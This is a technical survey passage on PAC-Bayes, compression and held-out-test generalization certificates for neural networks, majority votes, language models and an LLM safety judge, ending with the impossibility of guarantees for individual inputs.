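In practice, T has to be estimated from data. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the second-order bound in a form suited to optimization. With T̂ as the tandem loss on the bound set, it holds for all Q and all λ between 0 and 2 at once:

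$$R(\text{vote}) \le 4\left(\frac{\hat T}{1-\lambda/2} + \frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)\,n}\right).$$

The divergence counts twice because the bound concerns pairs of networks. Applying the Seeger-Maurer bound to T gives a slightly tighter result, but it helps little when the divergence is large. In the running example, even a tandem loss of zero on the bound set would only limit T to 7.7 percent and the vote's risk to 30.8 percent, which is worse than 17.4 percent.

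The second-order bound is tighter than the factor-two bound when the divergence is small and the networks err often but on different inputs. If the divergence is 20 nats, the average error on the 50,000 examples is 15 percent, and the tandem loss is 3 percent, the factor-two bound is 32.5 percent and the second-order bound is 15.3 percent.

The C-bound is harder to use because its denominator also contains quantities that must be estimated. Masegosa and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison on random forests in which the factor-two bound was usually tighter than several versions of the C-bound. With two classes, unlabeled data can help with the second-order bound, since measuring disagreement requires no labels. Masegosa and colleagues note that this helps only when there are far more unlabeled examples than labeled ones.

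These bounds also differ as training objectives. Minimizing the factor-two bound concentrates the weight on a few of the best voters, which removes the diversity that makes a vote useful. In experiments with random forests, Masegosa and colleagues found that minimizing the factor-two bound typically increased the test error, while minimizing the second-order bound typically did not.

### One identity for any fixed predictor

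Leblanc and Germain start from an exact relation between the risk of any fixed predictor h and R(Q). Let a be the average error rate of networks from Q on the inputs where h is right, and b their average error rate where h is wrong. Splitting R(Q) into these two cases and solving for the risk of h gives

$$R(h) = \frac{R(Q) - a}{b - a},$$

provided that a and b differ. If R(Q) is 8.7 percent, a is 4 percent and b is 80 percent, the risk of h is 6.2 percent.

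The identity shows why a vote is easier to certify than the mean network. When the vote is wrong, at least half of Q is wrong too, so b is at least one half. Setting b to one half and a to zero gives the factor-two bound. For the mean network, b has no such lower limit, and in the single-weight example it is only 0.8 percent.

One could estimate a and b from the sample. Leblanc and Germain prove bounds for this, but they require h to be fixed before the data arrive. The bound on b also uses only the examples that h gets wrong. If h had an error rate of 2 percent on 50,000 examples, only 1,000 would be available for estimating b. With a divergence of 2,000 nats, the guaranteed lower limit on b would be below 8 percent even if networks from Q erred on 90 percent of those 1,000 examples.

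The partition bound computes a lower limit on b from the voting weights instead of estimating b. If three voters have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the group with the least total weight that can still outvote the rest holds 0.6. So b is at least 0.6, and the vote's risk is at most R(Q)/0.6, or about 1.67 times R(Q). Finding this group is the partition problem, which is hard in general, but in Leblanc and Germain's experiments, with up to 1,250 voters, an existing algorithm took at most about a tenth of a second.

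They tested the bound on votes of decision stumps, which compare one feature with a threshold, and on random forests of 200 trees. The table gives the bound followed by the test error, both in percent. ADULT is the census dataset used earlier, CODRNA is about detecting non-coding RNA, and SENSOR is about the operating condition of motors.

| Dataset | Voters | Factor two | Second-order | Partition bound |
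|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | stumps | 46.9 / 22.2 | 52.9 / 15.8 | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| CODRNA | stumps | 40.2 / 12.0 | 47.4 / 11.7 | 24.7 / 23.6 |
| MNIST | trees | 26.9 / 8.0 | 44.7 / 4.4 | 23.6 / 22.6 |
| SENSOR | trees | 16.8 / 4.1 | 21.2 / 3.9 | 1.4 / 0.4 |

The partition bound was the lowest on all 12 datasets, but on CODRNA and MNIST the vote it certifies makes two to three times as many errors as the vote trained with the factor-two bound. This is probably because the method favors uneven weights. After training, it sets the smallest weights to zero and increases the largest ones whenever this lowers the bound. In the extreme case, one voter has all the weight, so b equals 1 and the factor of two disappears, but that voter then makes every prediction alone. On three of the smaller datasets, the partition bound was about half the factor-two bound at an identical test error, as one would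 expect if a single stump decided every answer.

The ADULT result comes instead from the choice of distribution. The partition bound was still 46.4 percent with a distribution over individual voters, which the factor-two bound also uses. It dropped to 23.2 percent only with a distribution over whole sets of voting weights. Even that is only slightly below the error rate of always predicting the lower income, since about 24 percent of the people in this dataset earn more than $50,000.

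The partition bound does not help when Q has a continuous density over network weights, because some group of networks then has exactly half of the probability. Leblanc and Germain leave the extension to neural networks to future work.

### Drawing a whole vote

Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues removed the factor of two in 2021 with a stochastic majority vote, in which the voters are fixed and Q is a distribution over sets of voting weights. Each draw from Q is a complete vote, so the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound directly limits the average risk of the drawn votes.

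One method draws the voters' weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per voter and produces nonnegative weights that sum to 1. With two classes, the average error over drawn votes has a closed form. On a given example, the total weight of the wrong voters follows a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the sums of the Dirichlet parameters of the wrong and the right voters. The chance that a drawn vote errs is the chance that this total is at least one half.

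The stochastic majority vote is still a randomized predictor, so Bastian and colleagues draw one set of voting weights, keep it, and apply the disintegrated bounds described earlier. They tested this on 15 datasets, with stumps for two-class problems and trees for the others. The table again gives the bound followed by the test error, in percent, averaged over ten runs. The last column uses the density-ratio bound.

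| Dataset | Factor two | Second-order | Vote redrawn for each input | One drawn vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODRNA | 49.5 / 23.5 | 60.6 / 22.9 | 15.9 / 12.8 | 18.2 / 14.7 |
| ADULT | 46.9 / 22.1 | 53.3 / 17.0 | 24.8 / 22.3 | 26.8 / 24.1 |
| MNIST | 47.2 / 22.4 | 44.8 / 14.3 | 15.9 / 14.9 | 16.0 / 14.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 / 25.3 | 58.7 / 21.1 | 22.6 / 21.4 | 22.6 / 21.4 |

Keeping one vote makes the result 2 to 2.3 percentage points worse on the first two datasets and almost no worse on the last two. On CODRNA, the drawn vote has a lower bound and a lower test error than the vote from Leblanc and Germain's partition method. On ADULT, its test error was 24.07 percent in all ten runs, so it probably predicted the lower income for everyone.

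The density-ratio bound was tighter than the Rényi bound on every dataset, whereas Viallard and colleagues usually found the reverse for neural networks. A likely reason is that a vote here has at most about a thousand weights, so noise in the density ratio disturbs training less.

For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Bastian and colleagues split the training data in half and trained the voters for each half on the other half, which gives two votes. The printed certificate bounds the average of their two risks. If that average is at most 16 percent, one of the votes could still have a risk of 32 percent. The proof also provides a separate bound for each vote, which applies when only that vote is deployed, but it is based on half the data.

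The same approach could work for a small ensemble of neural networks trained on separate data. Only the voting weights would then contribute to the divergence, however many parameters each network had.

### Networks whose average has a formula

For some networks one can compute the average prediction without sampling. In 2019, Letarte, Germain and colleagues, in *Dichotomize and Generalize*, worked this out for networks whose units output only +1 or −1, depending on the sign of their input. For a single such unit with Gaussian weights centered at w and a standard deviation of 1, the average output on input x is

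$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mathcal N(w,I)}\big[\mathrm{sgn}(v\cdot x)\big] = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt2\,\|x\|}\right),$$

where erf is the error function. It has the same sign as w·x, so for a linear classifier the vote and the mean network give the same answer. The factor-two bound therefore covers the mean network in this case.

A hidden layer makes the average harder to compute. With d hidden units, the exact average is a sum over all 2^d patterns of +1 and −1, weighted by their probabilities. That sum has 1,024 terms for 10 units and about 10^15 for 50. Letarte and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling between 10 and 10,000 patterns. Drawing new samples for each prediction makes the output random again.

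For deeper networks, they treat every path through the network as having its own copy of the weights. This lets them compute the average one layer at a time, but the divergence then counts changes to the early layers many times. With three hidden layers of 100 units each, it counts a change in the first layer 10,000 times.

Their certificates bound a linear loss, which is proportional to the distance between the averaged output and the correct label. Because this loss is linear in the output, the averaged network has the same risk as the randomized predictor. The bound on the averaged network's error rate is again twice the certificate. On the task of telling the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the certificate was 16.0 percent with a random prior and 3.3 percent with a prior trained on half the data. The bounds on the error rate were therefore 32.0 and 6.6 percent, while the test errors were 5.2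 and 2.7 percent.

The sum over patterns disappears if the output layer is linear and its weights are fixed. Averaging a hidden layer of sign units then gives an ordinary layer with the error function as its activation. The one-hidden-layer design of Biggs and Guedj mentioned earlier has this form, so the fixed network can be viewed as an average over random ones. If the loss is convex in the scores, a bound on the average loss of the random networks also holds for the fixed network, but bounding its error rate still requires a margin argument or an extra factor.

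### What a vote costs to run

A vote or an average of m networks takes m times the computation of one network. For a network with 10 billion weights stored in two bytes each, 100 sampled copies take up 2 terabytes. Storing only each weight's mean and standard deviation, plus 100 random seeds, takes about 40 gigabytes, but the computer has to regenerate the weights of each network whenever it runs the vote.

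A vote takes more computation than a single drawn network and gives a weaker certificate. With an odd number m of equally weighted networks, at least (m + 1)/2 must err for the vote to err, so the limit on the vote's error is 2m/(m + 1) times the limit for a single draw. In the running example, the limit is about 8.7 percent for one drawn network, 13.1 percent for a vote of three, 14.5 percent for a vote of five and 17.3 percent for a vote of 101. The actual error usually falls as networks are added. A single draw is therefore the better choice for certifying an error rate, unless the networks' errors overlap little enough for the second-order bound to help.

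Restricting the randomness to the last layer removes most of the computation needed to run the vote. The developer trains the earlier layers on the prior set, keeps them fixed, and runs them once per input. With two classes, a linear last layer and a Gaussian Q, the vote gives the same predictions as the mean network, so the developer doesn't need to take a vote.

Another option is to train one network to imitate the vote. The certificate does not cover this network, but its risk is at most the vote's risk plus the rate at which the two disagree. The developer can estimate that rate on fresh unlabeled inputs, running the full vote only for this test.

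## Certifying one exact network by compression or by held-out data

A discrete prior can certify a single network because it can give that network positive probability. Suppose a fixed decoder program turns bit strings into networks, and a network with a K-bit description gets prior probability 2^(−K). If Q puts all its weight on that network, its KL divergence from the prior is K ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

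The prior probabilities must add up to at most 1. Kraft's inequality guarantees this if no description is the beginning of another. Putting each file's length in front of it, in a suitable code, meets that condition and adds at most a few dozen bits at the sizes discussed here.

A description of 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, contributes 6,931 nats to the bound's complexity term. With 50,000 examples, 2 percent training error and δ = 0.05, the certificate is 18.7 percent. The running example's 2,000 nats and 8.7 percent would correspond to a description of about 2,900 bits.

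This bound doesn't need the PAC-Bayes machinery. Give each network a share δ2^(−K) of the allowed failure probability and apply the Chernoff bound to each one separately. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every describable network satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat r(w)\,\|\,R(w)\big) \le \frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The developer can train, compress and select in any way, as long as the decoder doesn't depend on the sample and the description contains everything needed to rebuild the network.

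### Getting a short description

A network with a million 32-bit weights has a 32-million-bit description, which is 444 nats per example when n is 50,000. A certificate is useful only if the description length is well under 1 nat per example.

Pruning sets most weights to zero, and quantization restricts the others to a few values. Subspace training goes further by limiting what the network can learn. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used it in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They write the weights as θ = θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix, and w contains only d trainable numbers. A random seed reproduces θ₀ and P, so the description only has to contain w. They round the entries of w to L learned levels and apply arithmetic coding, which gives common levels shorter codes. If H is the entropy of the levels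 in bits, the length is at most

$$\lceil dH\rceil + L\,(16 + \lceil\log_2 d\rceil) + 2 \text{ bits}.$$

With 1,000 trainable numbers, seven quantization levels and an entropy of 2.5 bits per number, the code length is 2,684 bits, whether the network has a million weights or a billion.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-4 change takes 8,000 numbers to describe instead of a million.

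One can also describe a network by the training examples that produced it, an approach called sample compression. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses it alongside model compression. If a fixed training procedure needs only 500 of 50,000 examples to produce the network, the other 49,500 act as a test set, but the bound must include a term of about 2,800 nats for the choice of which 500 to use. If the network errs on 2 percent of the remaining examples, the certified upper bound on its error rate is 10.6 percent.

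These certificates apply only to the network that the decoder outputs. If a developer compresses a trained network but deploys the original, the certificate doesn't cover the deployed network.

### Image classifiers

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) gave the first nonvacuous certificates for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For SqueezeNet, a small network that others had already compressed to 0.47 mebibytes, the paper's plain code-length bound limited the error to 98.6 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for random guessing.

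Their better-known bound of 96.5 percent applies to a randomized predictor. They pruned 67 percent of the weights of another small network, MobileNet, quantized the rest and added Gaussian noise to the nonzero weights. Because the noise made little difference to the predictions, they could subtract 102 kibibytes from the compressed size of 452 kibibytes. The randomized network misclassified 35 percent of the training images, and the pruned network misclassified 40 percent of the validation images.

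In their 2022 bounds, Lotfi and colleagues put all of Q's probability on one network. Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes and had a certified error of at most 11.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues' network had an effective size of 6.23 kilobytes and a certificate of 46 percent. The table gives Lotfi and colleagues' certificates in percent.

| Dataset | Untrained prior | Prior pretrained on another dataset | Prior trained on part of the same dataset |
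|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

With a pretrained prior, the decoder starts from the pretrained weights, so the description only has to cover the changes.

### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its usual loss is the log loss on the token that came next, averaged over tokens. The certificates below bound either this average or how often the model's top guess is wrong.

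The certificates keep the log loss bounded by smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over all V tokens. If the uniform part has weight α, the loss on any token is at most log₂(V/α) bits, or about 19 bits when V = 50,000 and α = 0.1.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) treats each document as one example, because tokens within a text depend on each other, and assumes that documents are drawn independently. The paper's networks have the GPT-2 architecture and were trained with both LoRA and subspace training. For the 124-million-weight version, the certified upper bound on the loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing.

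The compression badly damaged the model. Its validation loss was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally, and it often produced ungrammatical text. The normally trained model's bound was 70.76 bits, which is useless.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead of documents. Given the preceding text, the difference between a token's expected loss and its actual loss has mean zero, whatever came before. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to such sequences without requiring independence. If Δ is the range of the loss and m the number of tokens, then

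$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss on token } i \,\big|\, \text{preceding text}\big] \le \text{training loss} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{K\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bounded quantity is computed on the training contexts with only the next token redrawn, so the guarantee doesn't cover new contexts. If a training passage can continue in only one way, the redrawn token is always the original one, and a model that has memorized the passage looks perfect by this measure. Lotfi and colleagues respond that many contexts allow a wide range of continuations. They also approximated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9 percent correlation with average accuracy on other tasks.

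With so many more data points, quantizing a model after ordinary training was enough to get a useful bound. Lotfi and colleagues evaluated public two-bit versions of LLaMA2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Certified model | Unit of data | Limit on loss, bits per token | Limit on top-guess error | Loss of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 architecture, 124 million weights, subspace training | document | 12.12 | 96.4% | 15.62 |
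| GPT-2, 124 million weights, quantized | token | 7.61 | 74.8% | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, two-bit | token | 4.28 | 47.5% | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, two-bit | token | 6.39 | 58.3% | 14.97 |

The larger LLaMA2 model has the worse certificate because its description is ten times as long. At two bits per weight, the square-root term adds 6.4 percentage points to the smaller model's error rate and 20.1 points to the larger model's.

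Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by taking into account how much the loss varies. They studied models with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. For a model with N weights of b bits each, trained on D tokens, the complexity is C ≈ (N/D) b ln 2, and the limit in nats per token is

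$$\text{training loss} + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt C + \sqrt{2C} + \text{loss added by quantization}.$$

Σ measures the variation in the loss, and √(2C) is the amount that smoothing adds to the bound. In their example, with three bits per weight and 50,000 possible tokens, the terms after the training loss add up to about 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the certificate is about 3.8 nats, compared with a loss of about 11 nats for random guessing. They evaluated the bound at four bits per weight on Pythia, a family of open models, and it improved as the models grew.

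The certified model is both quantized and smoothed. The best α is about C/(1 + C), or one tenth in this example, so about one in ten tokens sampled from the certified model would be completely random. Smoothing doesn't change the model's top guess, so certificates for top-guess error don't have this problem. Finzi and colleagues note that a bound on next-token loss doesn't establish how good the model's generated text is.

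The newest certificates no longer depend on the number of weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by how it was trained. A student model repeatedly generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed, a teacher model trained on real data picks one, and the student trains on it. The description records only the teacher's picks. The number of bits needed to record each pick is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is small when they nearly agree.

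For models trained at 20 tokens per weight, the description takes about one bit per weight. In the formula above, going from four bits per weight to one reduces C ln V + √(2C) from about 2.0 to 0.6 nats. The resulting bounds were tighter than those for an idealized four-bit quantization that loses no accuracy, and they improved with scale.

The certificate covers the student but not the teacher, which learned from the real data. Calculating it doesn't require producing the actual description. Finding the right candidates would take time exponential in the divergence, so Qiu and colleagues sample the student's training text directly from the teacher and calculate an upper limit on the description's expected length. They show that the actual length would be close to the expected length under typical training conditions.

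### A safety judge with an 80-bit description

Descriptions can be much shorter when a model needs only a small adjustment. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They keep an existing safety classifier fixed and train a small adaptor. For Llama-Guard-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the smallest adaptor has one two-bit number per layer. It would take 576 bits with a separate 16-bit scale for each layer, but takes only 80 with a single shared scale.

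Marking where the description ends adds 11 bits, which brings the total description length to 63 nats. With 5,000 labeled responses and 10 percent training error, the certified upper bound on the error rate is about 16 percent. The shared scale gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of five safety classifiers, four benchmarks and two loss functions.

This certificate applies to the judge that a company deploys, as long as it deploys the quantized version. It assumes that the labeled prompts and responses are independent draws from the same distribution as those the judge will see later. The model being judged, its system prompt, its sampling settings and the mix of user prompts must therefore stay the same. The original safety classifier must also be independent of the labeled sample.

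### Extending the certificate to the original network

Bazinet and colleagues use unlabeled data to carry a certificate from a compressed network h to the original network f. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$R(f) \le R(h) + \Pr(f \text{ and } h \text{ disagree}).$$

Suppose h has the certificate of 18.7 percent from the start of this section, and h and f disagree on 100 of 10,000 fresh unlabeled inputs. Their true disagreement rate is then at most 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. Adding the two bounds gives f a certificate of 19.9 percent at a combined confidence of 90 percent. If the developer also uses the unlabeled inputs to choose h, the bound on disagreement needs its own correction for the length of h's description.

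The original network can have any architecture and training procedure. Bazinet and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on two language models that classified product reviews. The method makes sense when inputs are easy to collect but labels are hard to get, because anyone with labels for the same 10,000 inputs could certify f directly.

### The held-out test

Suppose a developer sets aside 10,000 labeled examples, trains a network on the rest, and counts 200 errors on the held-out examples. If the network's true error rate is p, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The certificate is the largest p for which 200 or fewer errors would have a probability of at least 5 percent. This gives an upper bound of 2.25 percent at 95 percent confidence.

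The test needs no prior, divergence or compression, and it applies to the exact network, with its original weights. It assumes the held-out examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest and that the developer fixed the network before looking at them. Choosing the best of 100 networks on the same examples requires replacing δ with δ/100, which raises the limit to 2.5 percent.

Compression bounds do far worse than held-out data on this measure. To match 2.25 percent at the same error rate, a network would need a description of only about 8 bits, even if the 10,000 held-out examples were added to the other 50,000. A network that makes one error on 24 held-out examples gets a limit of 18.3 percent, slightly lower than the limit from the 10,000-bit description with 50,000 examples.

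Held-out data would also give a much tighter bound for language models. If the normally trained GPT-2 model matched its validation loss of 4.35 bits on 10,000 fresh documents, smoothing its predictions with α = 0.01 and applying Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of about 4.6 bits. The document-level bound for the compressed model was 12.12 bits.

The same comparison applies to priors trained on part of the data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a certificate of 1.55 percent for a convolutional MNIST network. One could instead run a binomial test of the prior's mean network on the 30,000 examples left over from prior training. If its error on those examples equaled its test error of 1.04 percent, the test would certify this fixed network at 1.14 percent.

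In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues reported that when they used an optimizer to set the distance from a trained prior, the distance came out very small, and the bound became a variant of the Hoeffding bound on held-out data. On CIFAR-10, applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the trained prior gave a guarantee that matched or beat several published PAC-Bayes certificates.

### Reasons to use a compression bound anyway

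Lamb and colleagues argue that labeled safety data can be too scarce to set any aside, while a compression bound allows all of it to be used for training. The saving is usually small. If the error rate is the same in both cases, the two methods give about the same limit when the held-out share of the data is

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For the 80-bit judge, the break-even share is 4.5 percent. Holding out 200 of the 5,000 labeled responses would leave 4,800 for training. If the judge made 20 errors on the held-out responses, the upper limit on its error rate would be 14.2 percent, which is lower than the compression certificate. Losing 200 training examples is unlikely to do much harm to an adaptor with 32 two-bit numbers. The break-even share reaches 20 percent only for descriptions of about 17 bits or fewer.

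Not needing a test set is a clearer advantage when nobody knows exactly what a model was trained on. If test examples leaked into the training data, a held-out certificate is invalid. A code-length certificate is unaffected, because its bound already allows the network to depend on the sample in any way. The token-level certificates for LLaMA2 therefore hold even though Lotfi and colleagues did not know what Meta had trained the models on. A code-length certificate loses this protection when its decoder contains a pretrained model, as it does for the safety judge.

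The strongest case for these bounds is that they help explain why networks generalize. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10 in 2022, networks that fit the shuffled labels no longer compressed well, and every certified error bound was 100 percent. Shuffling the pixels removed convolutional networks' advantage over fully connected ones in both compressibility and certified error. A held-out test would detect the higher error rates but would not connect them to the length of the network's compressed description.

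For language models, the token-level guarantee also reflects more than simple word statistics. The best certificate for a table of short word sequences was 10.5 bits per token, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2.

The explanation is incomplete because a network that compresses poorly may still generalize well. In the 2022 image experiments, the bounds were better for smaller networks, although larger ones tend to have lower test error. By contrast, Qiu and colleagues found with their newer method that, among models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter descriptions. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened because the description grew faster than the training loss fell.

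## Checking whether the certificate covers a particular question

Suppose a fixed network has a valid certificate that bounds its error rate at 8.7 percent. The certificate bounds only the average error over queries drawn from the data distribution D. This is also true of the newest certificates for fixed predictors, such as those of Bastian and colleagues for a single majority vote. If a user's query is a random draw from D, the network answers it wrongly with a probability of at most 8.7 percent. But a user who asks about a rare disease also knows the query's topic, and the error rate on that topic can be far above the average.

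### From all queries to one class of queries

Let A be a class that makes up a share π of all queries, and let r be the certificate. The errors on A are some of the network's errors, so

$$\pi\cdot(\text{error rate on } A) = \Pr(\text{query in } A \text{ and wrong answer}) \le r, \qquad \text{error rate on } A \le \frac{r}{\pi}.$$

No tighter limit is possible without more information, because all the errors may fall in A. When π is at most r, the limit is 100 percent or more. A certificate of 8.7 percent therefore does not limit the error rate on any class that makes up less than 8.7 percent of queries. Under a continuous distribution, a single query has probability zero, so the certificate gives no limit for it, however small r is.

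*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95 percent of patients and wrong for every patient under 25. The r/π rule allows this whenever patients under 25 make up at most 5 percent of the total.

The table applies the rule to the 8.7 percent certificate and the 2.25 percent held-out certificate from the previous section. The last two columns show the overall certificate needed to limit the error rate on the class to 5 percent, and the number of held-out examples from D that the network would have to answer without error to get that certificate at 95 percent confidence.

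| Share of queries in the class | Limit from 8.7% | Limit from 2.25% | Overall certificate needed | Error-free examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 119 |
| 10% | 87% | 22.5% | 0.5% | 598 |
| 1% | none | none | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 0.1% | none | none | 0.005% | about 59,900 |

Testing the network on the class itself takes far less data. However rare the class is, 59 examples drawn from it, all classified correctly, are enough to bound the network's error rate on it at 5 percent. But the developer has to know which class matters and be able to collect examples of it.

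### A failure too rare to appear in the data

Changing the certified network's answers on a set of inputs with a total probability of 10⁻⁹ raises its risk by at most 10⁻⁹, so a true risk of at most 8.7 percent becomes at most 8.7000001 percent. A sample of 50,000 examples contains one of the changed inputs with a probability of about 5 in 100,000. Otherwise, the original and altered networks give the same answers on the whole sample, and a held-out test gives both the same certificate, which is correct for both to within 10⁻⁹.

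The complexity term hardly helps detect the alteration. If the alteration adds 200 bits to the description of the compressed network from the previous section, the certificate rises from 18.7 to 19.0 percent, which gives a reader no reason for suspicion. More data doesn't help much either, since it would take about 3 billion examples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one of the changed inputs. Cryptographic work shows that someone can choose such inputs so that nobody else can feasibly find them.

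This failure is negligible for a user whose queries are random draws from D. It matters to someone whose query happens to be one of the changed inputs, and to anyone worried that another person will enter one on purpose.

### Why no method can certify every input

A method that certified the error rate at each input separately would solve the problem, but research on conformal prediction shows that no useful method can do this without assumptions about D.

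Conformal prediction turns an ordinary predictor into one that returns a set of possible answers. In the simplest version, the user fits a model to part of the data, measures its errors on the rest, and makes every prediction interval just wide enough to have covered, say, 95 percent of those errors. The interval for a new input contains the correct answer with at least 95 percent probability, but this probability is again an average over inputs.

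Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, studied a stricter requirement, that the set contain the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε at almost every input, whatever the distribution D. They proved that only uninformative sets meet it. In Vovk's version for classification, each possible label must be in the set with probability at least 1 − ε at almost every input that individually has probability zero. With ten digits and ε = 5 percent, the set then contains at least 9.5 digits on average. When the answer is a number, the prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − ε.

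The proof is closely related to the example of the altered network, but it changes the data distribution instead of the network. Suppose a method leaves out some label y too often on a set E of inputs. We can shrink E until a training sample almost never contains any of its members. Let a second distribution be identical to D except that y is the correct label everywhere on E. Samples from the two distributions are almost always indistinguishable, so the method still leaves out y too often on E, which violates the requirement under the second distribution.

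Vovk's result also applies to certificates for single answers. Suppose a method either certifies one label for an input or abstains, and that at almost every input the probability of certifying a wrong label must be at most 5 percent. If abstaining is treated as returning the set of all labels, the result implies that with ten classes the method can certify an answer at a typical input for at most 5.6 percent of training samples. Vovk adds that the held-out estimate gives no guarantee for individual inputs either.

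The impossibility applies to guarantees that must hold for every distribution at a finite sample size. It does not apply to a single input with positive probability, such as a question that many users ask in exactly the same words, because a large enough sample contains many copies of it. Assumptions about D can also avoid the impossibility. Vovk cites informative sets that are valid at each input under a linear model with Gaussian noise. Lei and Wasserman construct sets whose coverage at each input approaches the target as the sample grows, if D is sufficiently smooth. Proposals to bound harm in a given context with a Bayesian posterior also assume a prior over how the data arise. However, assuming that D is smooth does not rule out the altered network, because the network itself need not be smooth.

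Barber and colleagues studied a compromise that requires a method to reach its target only in groups that make up at least a share π of the population. The r/π rule already meets this requirement. For example, covering 99.5 percent of cases overall guarantees 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up 10 percent or more of the population. They proved that when inputs are continuous, no distribution-free method produces intervals that are essentially shorter on average than those from this rule. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) notes that similar limits hold for other relaxed targets.

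A method can do better if it only has to cover certain groups. The improvement depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which is the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. For groups of the form "all inputs within some distance of a given point", the VC dimension is one more than the number of input coordinates. If the VC dimension is far below πn/(ln n)², a modified conformal method by Barber and colleagues gives nearly the best intervals of its kind. If it is 2n + 2 or more, no method improves on the simple solution, at least when the guarantee must hold for any data whose order carries no information.

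A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, which is more than the second threshold of 100,002 for 50,000 examples. Even "photographs similar to this one" is therefore too rich a collection of groups if similarity means distance between pixels, so a developer has to choose a much smaller collection.

### Groups chosen in advance

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists guarantees for given groups or labels among the feasible alternatives. In Vovk's experiments, a spam filter returned prediction sets with a target error rate of 5 percent. Averaged over eight runs, the actual error rate was 3.6 percent for legitimate email but 9.1 percent for spam. When Vovk calibrated the sets separately for each label, the rates were 5.1 and 5.2 percent. Vovk recommends keeping at least about 100 examples in a typical group.

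The groups may depend on the trained model, as long as the developer defines them without using the calibration data. For instance, a developer could group queries by the network's confidence in its answer and certify an error rate for the most confident group.

The same approach works for PAC-Bayes bounds. Within a group, the examples are independent draws from that group's own distribution, so the Seeger-Maurer bound applies with n equal to the number of examples in the group. The bound still includes the full divergence. In the running example, suppose that a group contains 1,000 of the 50,000 examples and that its empirical error is also 2 percent. With the divergence of 2,000 nats, the upper limit on the group's error is 88 percent. With a well-trained prior and a divergence of 5 nats, the limit would be 5.0 percent. A held-out test with 20 errors on 1,000 examples from the group would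 give a limit of 2.9 percent. Certifying several groups at once requires a union bound.

Atbir and colleagues bound a weighted average of the groups' risks under the least favorable weights, with limits on how far those weights may depart from a reference. One limit caps each group's weight at 1/α times its reference weight. With ten groups of equal reference weight and α = 0.2, no group can receive more than half the total weight. If this is the only restriction, the weighted average equals the mean risk of the two worst groups. At α = 0.1, it equals the risk of the worst group alone. The bounds apply either to the randomized predictor or to one network drawn from Q.

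Atbir and colleagues assume that every group appears in the training sample, so the altered inputs from the earlier example could not be one of the groups. A user may also be unsure which group's certificate to rely on. A patient may be over 60, a nonsmoker and diabetic, and the network may have a different error rate for each of these groups. All three certificates can be valid, but none gives the error rate for that patient. Barber and colleagues cautiously use the widest interval required by any sufficiently large group that contains the input.

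### Kinds of error and sizes of error

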